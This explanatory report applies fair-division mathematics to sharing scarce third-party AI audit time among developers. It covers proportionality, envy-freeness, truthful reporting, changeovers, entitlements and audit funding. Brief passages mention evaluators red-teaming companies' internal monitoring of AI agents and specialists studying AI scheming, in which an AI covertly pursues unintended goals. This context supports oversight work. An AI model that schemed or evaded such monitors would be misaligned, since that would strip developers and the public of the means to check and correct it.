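# Dividing scarce third-party audit time among AI developers: fair procedures and strategic claims

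## Why outside audit time is scarce, and what a fair division of it means

Third-party evaluators are people outside an AI company who test its models or check its claims about their safety, and report what they find. Developers of the most capable models bring them in before a release and, increasingly, while a model is still used only inside the company. Few people can do this job, so whoever runs an evaluation team must decide which developer gets the team's time, in which weeks and for how long.

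Fair division is the part of mathematics and economics that studies how to share a good among people who value its parts differently. Its modern study began during the Second World War, when Hugo Steinhaus asked his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster to extend to three or more people the old rule for two, in which one cuts the cake and the other chooses. The procedures that followed come with proofs about what each claimant will get, which makes them attractive to an evaluator who must divide its time among several developers. But the procedures rely on what the claimants report, so a developer that can get better weeks by overstating its need has a reason to do so. The usefulness of the approach depends on how much damage such overstatement does.

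### What outside evaluators do

The terms "evaluator" and "auditor" overlap. An evaluator in the narrow sense gives a model tasks, such as hacking or AI research, and measures how well it does them. An auditor also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as checking developers' safety and security claims, and judging their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first is the best anyone does today, the second is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, and the top two are not yet feasible.

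The evaluator this report mentions most often is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research is another specialist organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute does similar work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients.

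Jobs vary considerably in size. For a preliminary look at Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. The engagements listed in METR's *Updates* include two longer ones, both attempts to defeat a company's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks on OpenAI's. "Audit time" here means the working time of an outside evaluation team, measured in team-weeks (one team working for one week).

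### Short windows and small teams

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Often several testers share one connection to the model with a usage cap, which they hit before a large test can finish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues had described the same thing in January 2026 in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, noting that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other assessments run past 20 business days.

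This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the developer sets the length of the testing window, and an evaluator with a hundred idle staff would get the same five days. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that windows are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". If that were the only constraint, a rule for dividing evaluators' time would help little, since the scarce resource would be developers' willingness to give access.

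The better evidence is about headcount. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider visit to METR's office in August, puts the staff at 35. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said during the visit that she would like a team many times larger and that METR was held back by a lack of people, not money. It was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still could not find enough candidates. METR's fundraising supports her account, with reported commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. Besides developers, governments, other companies and even religious groups have approached METR for help.

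Then, on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who also received company equipment and workspace. That is about one in six of METR's August staff. If six developers each asked for the same, METR would need 36 people, one more than its entire August staff, including operations. Other evaluators could take on some of that work, and METR has been hiring, but the demand would still be hard to meet. Once a developer gives evaluators access for months, the main limit becomes the number of evaluators available rather than the length of the access window. Only one company has gone this far with METR, so the arrangement is more a sign of where the field is heading than a description of current practice.

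Brundage and colleagues want the supply of audit providers to grow rapidly, and they propose an accreditation programme to protect quality as it does. But few people have the mixture of technical and governance knowledge the work takes, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the companies due for auditing often lure them away with lucrative offers. The need for independence shrinks the pool further. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate, and Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to the companies they would be policing. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading labs are well suited to the job. Supply may be different in three years, but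 it is close to fixed within a single quarter, which is the period an audit calendar has to cover.

### Where the new demand comes from

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

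- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

The third layer is the relevant pledge. Because the controls cover training as well as deployment, a careful auditor cannot wait until release to begin, and the work needs ongoing auditor time.

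We don't yet know how firm that demand is. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. A company could meet the third layer with a superficial audit by a friendly firm. However, some developers show signs of doing more. Anthropic has its arrangement with METR, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators.

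European rules push the same way but don't set an amount. According to Kahn, the EU's AI Act did not explicitly call for audits of how developers evaluate their models as of January 2026. The Code of Practice that accompanies it asks developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Charnock and colleagues add that developers who sign the Code owe those evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, so a developer can read it as five days or five weeks. The United States had no federal AI regulation in January 2026, and the president had signed an order against states that write their own. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but does not require them to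 commission an audit.

People also want evaluators to do more kinds of work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) lists several: verifying promises to slow development, judging safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and auditing whether companies follow their own policies. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks much of this discussion assumes more than the science can support, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. If that is right, a team-week of audit time may provide less assurance than its buyers expect, which gives them another reason to want several.

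Early in 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise that covered their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents periodic assessment of a whole company as more promising, for risks from misaligned AI, than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. Release dates bunch together and slip, but periodic reviews can be scheduled in advance, which makes it easier for an evaluator to divide its time among developers.

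### Who gets the evaluators now

Each evaluator currently negotiates its own terms with each developer. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Terms can vary considerably even between the same two parties, as they did between METR and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation ran under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done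 so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR's own record shows the results of this system. The list of model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has 15 entries, from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are labelled "partnership", and all of these concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR evaluated without their developers' involvement. The list suggests that audit time goes to developers who are willing to receive it, but it isn't enough to show that the division is unfair. OpenAI and Anthropic may have asked most often, or had the models most in need of testing, and Google and Meta did take part in the joint exercise early in 2026.

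Most scarce services are allocated by price. METR, however, accepts no compensation for this work, and an auction would let the richest developer buy the most convenient weeks and make the evaluator dependent on its money. Brundage and colleagues want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Without a price, audit time has to be allocated by a queue, personal acquaintance, the evaluator's own judgement, or an explicit rule.

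An operator can account for risk and still divide audit time fairly, although there is a good case for letting evaluators go where they know the danger is greatest, perhaps without regard to fair shares. The operator can first give the riskier developer a larger entitlement, meaning the share of the pool that a claimant has a right to before anyone asks about preferences. Risk determines only the size of each share, so the operator can then divide the calendar to give each developer its share in the weeks that suit it.

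An explicit rule needs a pool, which is the stock of audit time to share out in one round, and an operator who divides it. Neither exists for AI audits in 2026. An evaluator could start operating a pool of its own time by announcing how many team-weeks it has next quarter and inviting claims. This requires no law or new institution and is the most likely beginning, although an evaluator that depends on voluntary access will find it hard to hold a large developer to an unwelcome result. A second candidate is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modeled on the PCAOB, the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its proposed purpose is to oversee audit quality, so dividing time would be an extra duty. The European AI Office, which already pays METR for technical assistance, could run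 a pool for developers under the Code. The accord's signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly about standards, could run one among themselves, but the claimants would then be deciding their own shares. No known published proposal applies the methods of fair division to evaluators' time, so the application is this report's own.

### Cake, shares and envy

In the literature on fair division a cake is any divisible resource whose parts are worth different amounts to different claimants. Land is one example and broadcast time another. The cake here is the calendar of a single audit team over 12 weeks, with positions running from 0 to 12, so that week 1 lies between 0 and 1 and week 12 between 11 and 12:

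C = [0, 12]

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want the team. Alder mostly wants the first four weeks, as a company might if it planned a release in the fifth. Birch also prefers early weeks, but less strongly. Cedar has no preference about timing. The table shows how many points each developer assigns to each week.

| Developer | Each of weeks 1–4 | Each of weeks 5–8 | Each of weeks 9–12 | Total | One-third share |
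|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 | 5 | 5 | 120 | 40 |
| Birch | 15 | 10 | 5 | 120 | 40 |
| Cedar | 10 | 10 | 10 | 120 | 40 |

Each developer's points total 120, so nobody gains weight by using bigger numbers. The points only compare weeks within one developer's calendar. Alder gives week 1 twice as many points as Cedar does, but that isn't evidence that an audit that week would do Alder twice as much good. The points are also based on the assumption that every developer wants more audit time, though some may want less.

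Value density is how much a claimant values each moment of the calendar. Write it vᵢ(x) for claimant i at position x. The value of a piece A is then the sum over its moments:

Vᵢ(A) = ∫ vᵢ(x) dx, taken over A

Alder's density is 20 up to position 4 and 5 after that, so the two weeks from position 3 to position 5 are worth 20 + 5 = 25 to Alder. Adding the values assumes that a week is worth the same regardless of which other weeks come with it. This is a simplification, because three consecutive weeks can be worth more to an audit than three scattered ones.

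A division is proportional if each of the n claimants gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own measure. With Aᵢ for the piece that goes to claimant i:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(C)/n, for every i

For the three developers this means 40 points each. Giving them equal amounts of time doesn't guarantee that. If the operator gives Cedar weeks 1–4, Birch weeks 5–8 and Alder weeks 9–12, each has four weeks, but Alder's are worth only 20 points to it, half of its fair share. If Alder and Cedar swap, Alder's weeks are worth 80 points to it, and Birch and Cedar value theirs at 40 each, so the division is proportional.

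Birch may still object. It has weeks 5–8, worth 40 to it, and it can see that Alder has weeks 1–4, which Birch values at 60. A division is envy-free if no claimant values another's piece above its own:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ), for every i and j

Envy-freeness is the stronger demand, provided that the operator gives out the whole cake. The proof is short. Take any claimant i in an envy-free division. Its own piece is worth at least as much to it as each of the n pieces, itself included. Add up these n inequalities:

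n · Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(A₁) + Vᵢ(A₂) + … + Vᵢ(Aₙ) = Vᵢ(C)

The equality holds because the pieces together make up the cake and values add. Dividing both sides by n shows that claimant i has at least 1/n of the total, as proportionality requires. The converse fails with three claimants, as the example of Birch shows, but it holds with two, because a claimant who values its own share at half or more must value the other's at half or less.

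The proof that an envy-free division gives everyone a fair share depends on the whole cake being handed out. If the operator sends the team to nobody, every piece is worth 0 and no developer envies another, but all three are 40 points short of a fair share. Less extreme shortfalls might occur if a procedure sets disputed weeks aside to avoid conflict, or if a week lapses because a model is late. In such cases the operator has to check separately that each developer gets a fair share.

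Splitting every week into three equal parts, one for each developer, passes both tests, because each developer gets exactly 40 points and none prefers another's share. But the team would have to change companies twice a week, each time with new credentials and new systems to learn. The division also wastes value, because giving Alder weeks 1–4, Birch weeks 5–8 and Cedar weeks 9–12 would leave Birch and Cedar with the same 40 points each and raise Alder to 80. A division is Pareto-optimal if no other division would make one claimant better off and none worse off, so equal slices are not Pareto-optimal.

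To find such improvements the operator has to know the numbers in the table, and only the developers know them. They depend on release plans, on staff who must be free to help the auditors, and perhaps on problems that a company has not disclosed. Some procedures ask for the complete table. Others put only a few questions about the worth of particular pieces, in what the literature calls the Robertson-Webb model. Either way the operator works from reports. A truthful rule is one under which no claimant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If fᵢ is the piece that the rule gives to claimant i, rᵢ any report that i might make, and r₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else:

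Vᵢ(fᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ Vᵢ(fᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)), for every i, rᵢ and r₋ᵢ

On the left claimant i reports its true density, on the right anything it likes, and it judges both results by its true values.

Many procedures offer only a weaker property, the honest claimant's guarantee, which is what a claimant is sure to get by answering truthfully, whatever the others do. A developer might be certain of 40 points if it tells the truth and still be able to get 55 with a well-chosen lie. The guarantee protects honest developers from very bad results but doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest. It is easy to confuse with the full definition because some writers call both of them truthfulness. Equal slices satisfy the full definition trivially, since the operator ignores the reports. Any rule that does better has to respond to what developers report, so it may reward a false report.

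## Describing the pool and setting entitlements

Before asking developers which weeks they want, an operator has to describe the available audit time in more detail than "one team, 12 weeks" and say how much of it each developer can claim. Cake-cutting procedures assume that claimants always want more, that the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, that a cut can be made anywhere without loss, that claimants care only about their own pieces, and that auditors are interchangeable. Each of these assumptions can fail for audit time. The operator can fix some of these failures by changing the terms of the offer, but others limit what it can promise.

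### Developers who would rather have less

A developer wants audit time when a finished audit clears the way for a release or lets it tell customers that an outsider has checked its claims. It may want less when the audit is likely to expose faults. In a voluntary pool, this reluctance does little harm to the division, because a developer needn't claim weeks it doesn't want. But if a regulator makes audits compulsory, the operator has to assign time to developers who don't want it, and the weeks become a burden to divide among them.

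Mathematicians call this chore division, and *Chore division on a graph* (2018) traces the problem to Gardner in 1978. The claimants' numbers now measure costs, so the fairness conditions turn round. In the definitions that Sanpui (2023), in *Chore Cutting*, uses, a division is proportional if each claimant bears at most 1/n of the total cost by its own measure, and envy-free if no claimant would bear less by taking another's piece:

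Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(C)/n, for every i

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(Aⱼ), for every i and j

Suppose the points that Alder, Birch and Cedar assign measure burdens instead of benefits. Giving Cedar weeks 1–4, Birch weeks 5–8 and Alder weeks 9–12 left Alder with half its fair share when the points were benefits. With burdens, the same division is proportional, because Alder bears 20 points and the other two bear 40 each. Giving Alder weeks 1–4 was generous when the points were benefits, but with burdens Alder bears 80 points, twice its fair share. An operator who misjudges whether developers want the audit can therefore get the division backwards.

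Dividing chores takes more than running a cake-cutting procedure with every value made negative. *N-person envy-free chore division* (Peterson and Su, 2009) adapts ideas from cake cutting but shows that chores need new ones as well. For three claimants, a well-known envy-free procedure for cake needs at most five cuts, while a comparable one for chores needs nine. This is partly because of leftovers. A cake procedure can set trimmings aside and share them out later, which benefits whoever gets some, but someone has to take the trimmings from a chore and is made worse off by them.

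Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, give a procedure that always finds an exactly envy-free division of chores among n claimants with at most n! · 2²⁵ⁿ⁺¹⁸ questions. For three claimants, that limit is about 6 × 10²⁸, although much shorter procedures exist for so few. If the procedure may make random choices, the expected number of questions grows no faster than n¹² log(2n), for both cake and chores.

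Dividing audit time is harder still when developers have mixed feelings about it. A developer might welcome auditors before a release but dread them during the launch. Segal-Halevi (2017), in *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven*, points out that cut-and-choose still works for two claimants, and proves that for three there is always an envy-free division that gives each a single stretch of time. But Farhadi and Hajiaghayi prove that, for three or more claimants, no procedure for finding an envy-free division can keep the expected number of questions below a limit that holds for all possible preferences. This is true even if each claimant may have several pieces and the division need only be approximately envy-free. Their proof uses preferences in which larger and larger gains and losses cancel out, so it doesn't cover a scheme that caps how many points a week can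 be worth, for or against.

The operator has a simpler way out, which is to fix the number of weeks each developer gets and let preferences decide only which weeks. Suppose each of the three gets four weeks. Add the same number c to a developer's points for every week. The condition for a proportional division becomes:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) + 4c ≥ (Vᵢ(C) + 12c)/3 = Vᵢ(C)/3 + 4c

The 4c on each side cancels, as it does in comparisons between pieces. The operator can therefore raise a developer's points until none is negative without changing which divisions are fair, whether or not the developer wants auditors.

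Giving each developer the same amount of time adds a condition to the division. *Exact Cut Complexity of Equal-Length Proportional Cake Cutting* (2026) analyzes how many cuts are needed to give each of n claimants exactly 1/n of the length and at least 1/n of the value. Without the condition on length, n − 1 cuts are enough. Two cuts are still enough for the three developers with that condition, since each can have a single four-week stretch worth at least 40 points to it. Other preferences could require more cuts, and with each extra cut the team has to move to another company once more.

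### Short visits and changeovers

Adding up values week by week makes sense only if a short visit is worth something. An audit team may need a fortnight to learn a company's systems before it can find anything, and a team that is too small may never get that far. *Towards More Expressive Cake Cutting*, by Caragiannis, Lai and Procaccia, models claimants who get no value from small "crumbs" of cake. It presents an approximately proportional procedure and shows that no other can guarantee more in the worst case.

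Even the best guarantee can be worthless when the minimum useful length is long. *Mind the Gap* (Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2020) gives the example of n identical claimants who care only about the length of their pieces. At least one must get 1/n of the total or less, and if that is too short to be useful, that claimant gets nothing of value. Suppose an audit takes at least five weeks to find anything. Splitting 12 weeks equally among three developers would give each only four weeks, but two developers could have had six weeks each. In such cases, the operator should announce a minimum stay, admit only as many developers as the calendar can hold, and let the others go first next time.

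The right minimum length depends on the job. METR's attempts to defeat two companies' monitoring systems took three weeks each, while certification in aviation takes months, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Changeovers also take time, partly because the team should properly close its access to one company's systems before moving to the next. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists compromised credentials and lingering access among seven categories of security risk from outside evaluation. Cutting changeovers short to save audit days would make these risks worse.

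Elkind and colleagues study cakes on which neighbouring pieces must lie at least a fixed distance apart. One of their examples is computer time, where a machine must erase one user's data before the next user starts. When each claimant must also get a single stretch, a proportional division may be impossible. If three developers all had Cedar's preferences and each changeover took a week, the two changeovers would leave ten weeks of work, and the developers could get only 33⅓ points each instead of 40.

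The authors therefore replace the proportional share with the maximin share. Imagine that a developer cuts the calendar into n stretches with the required gaps, knowing that it will get the worst of them. The maximin share is the most it can secure this way:

MMSᵢ = max over P of min over j of Vᵢ(Pⱼ)

Here P is any way of cutting the calendar into stretches P₁ to Pₙ separated by gaps of at least s. With one-week changeovers, Cedar's maximin share is 33⅓ points, and Alder's and Birch's are each about 31.7. Alder can get its share by cutting the calendar into the stretches 0–1.58, 2.58–4.67 and 5.67–12.

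Elkind and colleagues prove that there is always a division that gives every claimant its maximin share, and they show how to find it. The operator asks each developer how far a stretch starting at 0 must run to be worth its maximin share. Alder names 1.58, Birch 2.11 and Cedar 3.33. The earliest mark wins, so Alder gets 0–1.58. After a week's changeover, the operator asks Birch and Cedar the same question starting from 2.58. Birch's mark of 5.04 is the earlier, so it gets 2.58–5.04. After another week's changeover, Cedar gets the rest, 6.04–12, which is worth 59.6 points to it.

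The method works because the winner's stretch ends no later than the first stretch in each loser's own ideal division. Each loser's remaining stretches are still whole, and at least one of them is left for it at the end. A stretch's value need not equal the sum of its parts' values, as long as extending a stretch never lowers its value. The maximin share is only a minimum, however. With the same changeovers, the operator could give Alder weeks 0–2, Birch weeks 3–6.5 and Cedar weeks 7.5–12, for 40, 40 and 45 points. The developers value different weeks, which makes up for the two weeks lost to changeovers.

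Once changeovers take days, it is better for the operator to collect preferences as complete tables of points than through Robertson-Webb questions. A computer can quickly find the exact maximin shares from the tables. No finite number of questions is guaranteed to reveal a claimant's exact share, even when there are only two stretches to cut, although the operator can use them to approximate it as closely as it likes.

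The maximin-share guarantee fails if each claimant may have up to two separate stretches of time. Elkind and colleagues describe an example with two claimants in which no division gives both their maximin shares. An evaluator that wants to visit once during training and again before release would have to treat the visits as separate rounds or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Rivals and specialists

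Alder and Birch may be competing for the same customers. If Alder's audit finishes first, Alder may launch first, and Birch loses something even though its own weeks are unchanged. Economists call such an effect an externality. Brânzei, Procaccia and Zhang, in *Externalities in Cake Cutting*, include it by giving each claimant a value for every other claimant's piece as well as its own. If Vᵢ,ⱼ(Aⱼ) is what claimant i gets from the piece that goes to j, its total is:

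Vᵢ(A) = Vᵢ,₁(A₁) + Vᵢ,₂(A₂) + … + Vᵢ,ₙ(Aₙ)

Envy now needs a new definition, because a swap also changes what the other claimant has. A division is swap envy-free if no claimant would gain by swapping pieces with another. It is swap stable if no claimant would gain from any swap, including one between two others. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a swap-stable division of the whole cake is always proportional. When value densities are continuous, such a division always exists with at most (n − 1)n² cuts for n claimants, or 18 for three. But even with two claimants, no finite procedure that queries one value at a time can always find a proportional division. The most such procedures can guarantee is 1/n² of the total, or a ninth for three claimants.

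These results assume that the piece one claimant receives can only help the others. That may be true of some audits, as when a team finds a flaw that several companies share. But an audit that lets one developer launch early harms its rivals. Brânzei and colleagues leave harmful externalities for future work, giving the example of Coca-Cola losing out when Pepsi gets the best advertising slots. Some of their positive results no longer hold when externalities are harmful.

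Suppose Birch loses 5 points for each of weeks 1–4 that Alder gets. If Alder gets weeks 1–4, Birch gets 5–8 and Cedar gets 9–12, Birch ends up with 40 − 20 = 20 points. Birch would be better off if Alder and Cedar swapped. Cedar wouldn't mind, but Alder would fall from 80 points to 20.

An operator shouldn't give Birch this protection. Audits aren't meant to delay competitors, and if the rules counted this kind of loss, every developer would have a reason to claim one. The operator can ask developers to score weeks only by how useful they are for their own audits, but it can't tell whether Birch has added points to keep Alder out. It can also require a developer to have a model and staff ready for the weeks it claims, and take back weeks it doesn't use. These requirements make blocking harder, but a company with a real audit to schedule can still do it.

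The calendar discussed so far belongs to one team, but a larger pool would contain teams with different skills. Hurel and colleagues describe Apollo Research as specialising in scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and Irregular as concentrating on cybersecurity. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Further specialisation is likely, and Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend that AI auditors concentrate on one or two subfields. A week of a biology team's time cannot replace a week of a cybersecurity team's, so counting both in one total of team-weeks would be misleading.

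The operator can treat each speciality's calendar as a separate cake. If each of the n developers gets at least 1/n of the value of every calendar, it gets at least 1/n of the whole, because the values of different calendars add up. But dividing each calendar separately can waste a lot of value. Suppose one of two developers values the biology calendar at 90 points and the cyber calendar at 30, and the other has the opposite values. Giving each developer half the value of each calendar yields 60 points each, while giving each the whole calendar it values more yields 90. The operator can get such gains by dividing the calendars together, provided that no developer has to host two teams at once when it has staff for only one.

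### What a developer's share should depend on

All the shares so far have been equal. In general, the operator gives each developer i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and promises it that fraction of the total value:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ wᵢ · Vᵢ(C), for every i

The standard procedures can handle unequal entitlements, for instance by letting a developer with a double entitlement take part as two claimants. This may require extra visits. Elkind and colleagues note that with unequal entitlements it can be impossible to give every claimant its share in a single stretch, even when changeovers take no time.

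Equal weights require no judgement about anyone's models, which is a considerable advantage while nobody agrees on how to measure risk. They also suit developers who have made the same promise, as the six companies did in the White House accord. They are easy to justify, which helps an operator who depends on voluntary access. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a claimant. If Alder registered a subsidiary as a fourth claimant, each share would fall from 40 points to 30, and Alder would control two shares. To avoid rewarding whoever submits the most applicants, the operator has to treat companies under common ownership as one claimant and set a minimum for entry.

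The argument for weighting audit time by risk is that a week spent on a model that could help someone build a weapon is likely to prevent more harm than a week spent on a weaker one. Brundage and colleagues report that they already choose assessments partly by the system's expected risk and partly by what they can learn from the work. Stein and colleagues, who compared nine American auditing regimes, advise government institutes to concentrate on AI systems whose risks are high or uncertain, whose developers' claims are costly to verify and whose audits involve sensitive information.

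An operator needs to know the risk before the audit that would help measure it, so it has to rely on earlier audits, public tests or what the developer says. The developer may exaggerate or play down the danger depending on whether it wants to be audited. A coarse scale, with perhaps three levels that an outside panel sets before the round, would leave less to argue over than a precise score.

A developer's size, measured by revenue or computing power, is easier to observe and harder to dispute than the danger its models pose. A large developer may have more models, more internal uses of AI and more safeguards to check, so the same depth of audit takes longer, and more people are exposed if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such proxies can be easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but warn that a measure can go out of date. Regulators first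 relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training, but later stages of training and the computing power used to run a model have since become more important. Because a small company can also build a dangerous model, size is a poor guide to who needs an audit most, though it is a reasonable guide to how long a thorough one takes.

The case for charging developers for audit time is stronger than critics usually allow. Points cost nothing to claim, but a developer that must pay for week 1 will think hard about whether it needs that week. The fees could also fund training for more auditors. However, willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, and METR has found that more money doesn't produce more staff in the short run.

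Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies, so nobody can assess their risk or size. Equal weights are therefore the natural choice, and each company keeps its claim to 40 points.

### Whether fairness among developers is the right aim

Audits are meant to protect people who have no say in how audit time is divided. Stein and colleagues argue for audits partly on the ground that developers may severely harm third parties who never agreed to bear the risk. One might therefore object that fairness among developers is the wrong goal, since the public gains nothing when Birch stops envying Alder. On this view, an operator should send its team wherever it expects to prevent the most harm, and follow developers' preferences only when doing so wouldn't reduce the harm prevented.

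Basing entitlements on risk is broadly the right reply, but whether it works depends on what the weights measure. Suppose an operator decides that Alder's models are the most dangerous and gives Alder half the entitlements, with a quarter each for Birch and Cedar. Half of Alder's total is 60 points, and three early weeks are worth exactly 60 points to Alder, so it would receive its full entitlement with only a quarter of the team's time. A developer with strong preferences about timing can therefore be satisfied with little scrutiny, which is the opposite of what the operator wanted.

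The weights should therefore set each developer's number of weeks before its share of points. With the same entitlements, Alder gets six weeks, and Birch and Cedar get three each. The fair procedure then has to give Alder weeks that it values at 60 points or more, and Birch and Cedar weeks that they each value at 30 or more. It can do this by giving Alder weeks 1–4 and 11–12, which Alder values at 90 points, Birch weeks 5–7, which Birch values at 30, and Cedar weeks 8–10, which Cedar values at 30. No division with these lengths gives all three developers their shares in one unbroken stretch each, so Alder has to host the team twice. As with equal lengths, whether a developer wants to be audited at all does not affect which divisions are fair.

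Part of the objection still holds, because the public also cares about dates. An audit that finishes after a dangerous model is in use may be too late, even if the timing suits the developer. The operator should rule out weeks that would make an audit too late before it asks developers for their preferences, even if a developer dislikes the weeks that remain.

Within those limits, treating developers fairly also serves the public. Evaluators still depend on companies to let them in voluntarily, and a developer that thinks its rivals always get the best weeks has a reason to stop cooperating. If audits become compulsory, that argument weakens, and the operator can give more weight to public safety and less to developers' convenience.

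### Who pays the auditor

Even if developers shouldn't be able to buy audit weeks, someone has to pay for them. Brundage and colleagues report that most assessors of AI systems are now funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They worry about auditors competing for contracts from the companies they assess, and point to how financial auditing became a rubber stamp before the 2008 crisis. An auditor who hopes for another contract may give the client the benefit of the doubt without realizing it.

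They list several alternatives:

- insurers pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk;
- a regulator runs a fund that pays auditors;
- businesses that use AI in regulated or high-stakes work contribute;
- the whole industry pays a levy to an independent body.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these, because there is little evidence yet on how well they work. Stein and colleagues favour funding government institutes and outside auditors through a mixture of public money and industry fees.

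A levy is the best way to fund a pool because it separates what a developer pays from the audit time it gets. The operator could charge in proportion to revenue and set entitlements by risk, so a rich company with a safe model would pay a lot and get little time. The company would be paying to make its industry safer, which justifies the charge even though the company may call it unfair. If larger payments bought more audit time, the levy would work like an auction. Auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole for money, so a body outside the industry should set the rate.

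### Medical devices and priority review vouchers

Other regulators have shared out scarce reviewers for years. In the European Union, makers of most higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Each maker chooses a notified body, signs a contract with it and pays it. No one sets entitlements, so a maker's place in the queue depends on which notified body will accept it and when.

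The European Commission surveys these bodies regularly. All 52 answered the 18th survey, which the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) carried out with two partners, and the institute counted 53 in the 20th. Chen (2026) reports from the 18th survey that the bodies had received 33,175 applications and issued 17,549 certificates under the EU's medical device regulation by October 2025, and estimates that more than 15,000 applications were still waiting. The queue was probably shorter, because the difference between the two totals also includes applications that the bodies refused.

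A shortage of reviewers explains only some of the long delays. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which uses figures the Commission released in August 2025, reports that 60% of bodies take 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and a product together, and another 29% take 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer has the file for 58% of that time. The most common reasons for refusal are an incomplete application (39%) and a device outside the body's field (26%).

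A developer should show that its model, documents and staff are ready before its audit weeks begin, because an operator that allocates audit time without checking could lose much of its calendar to waiting. An operator with specialist teams should also publish what each team can assess, or developers will waste claims on the wrong team.

Supply has grown, though more slowly recently. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that members of the bodies' European association issued nearly twice as many certificates in 2024 as in 2023, up from 5,727 to 11,292, but that the number rose by only 45% in 2025. More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to a study for the Commission. A shorter queue can therefore mean applicants have given up, so an operator of an audit pool should count the developers who stop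 asking for audits.

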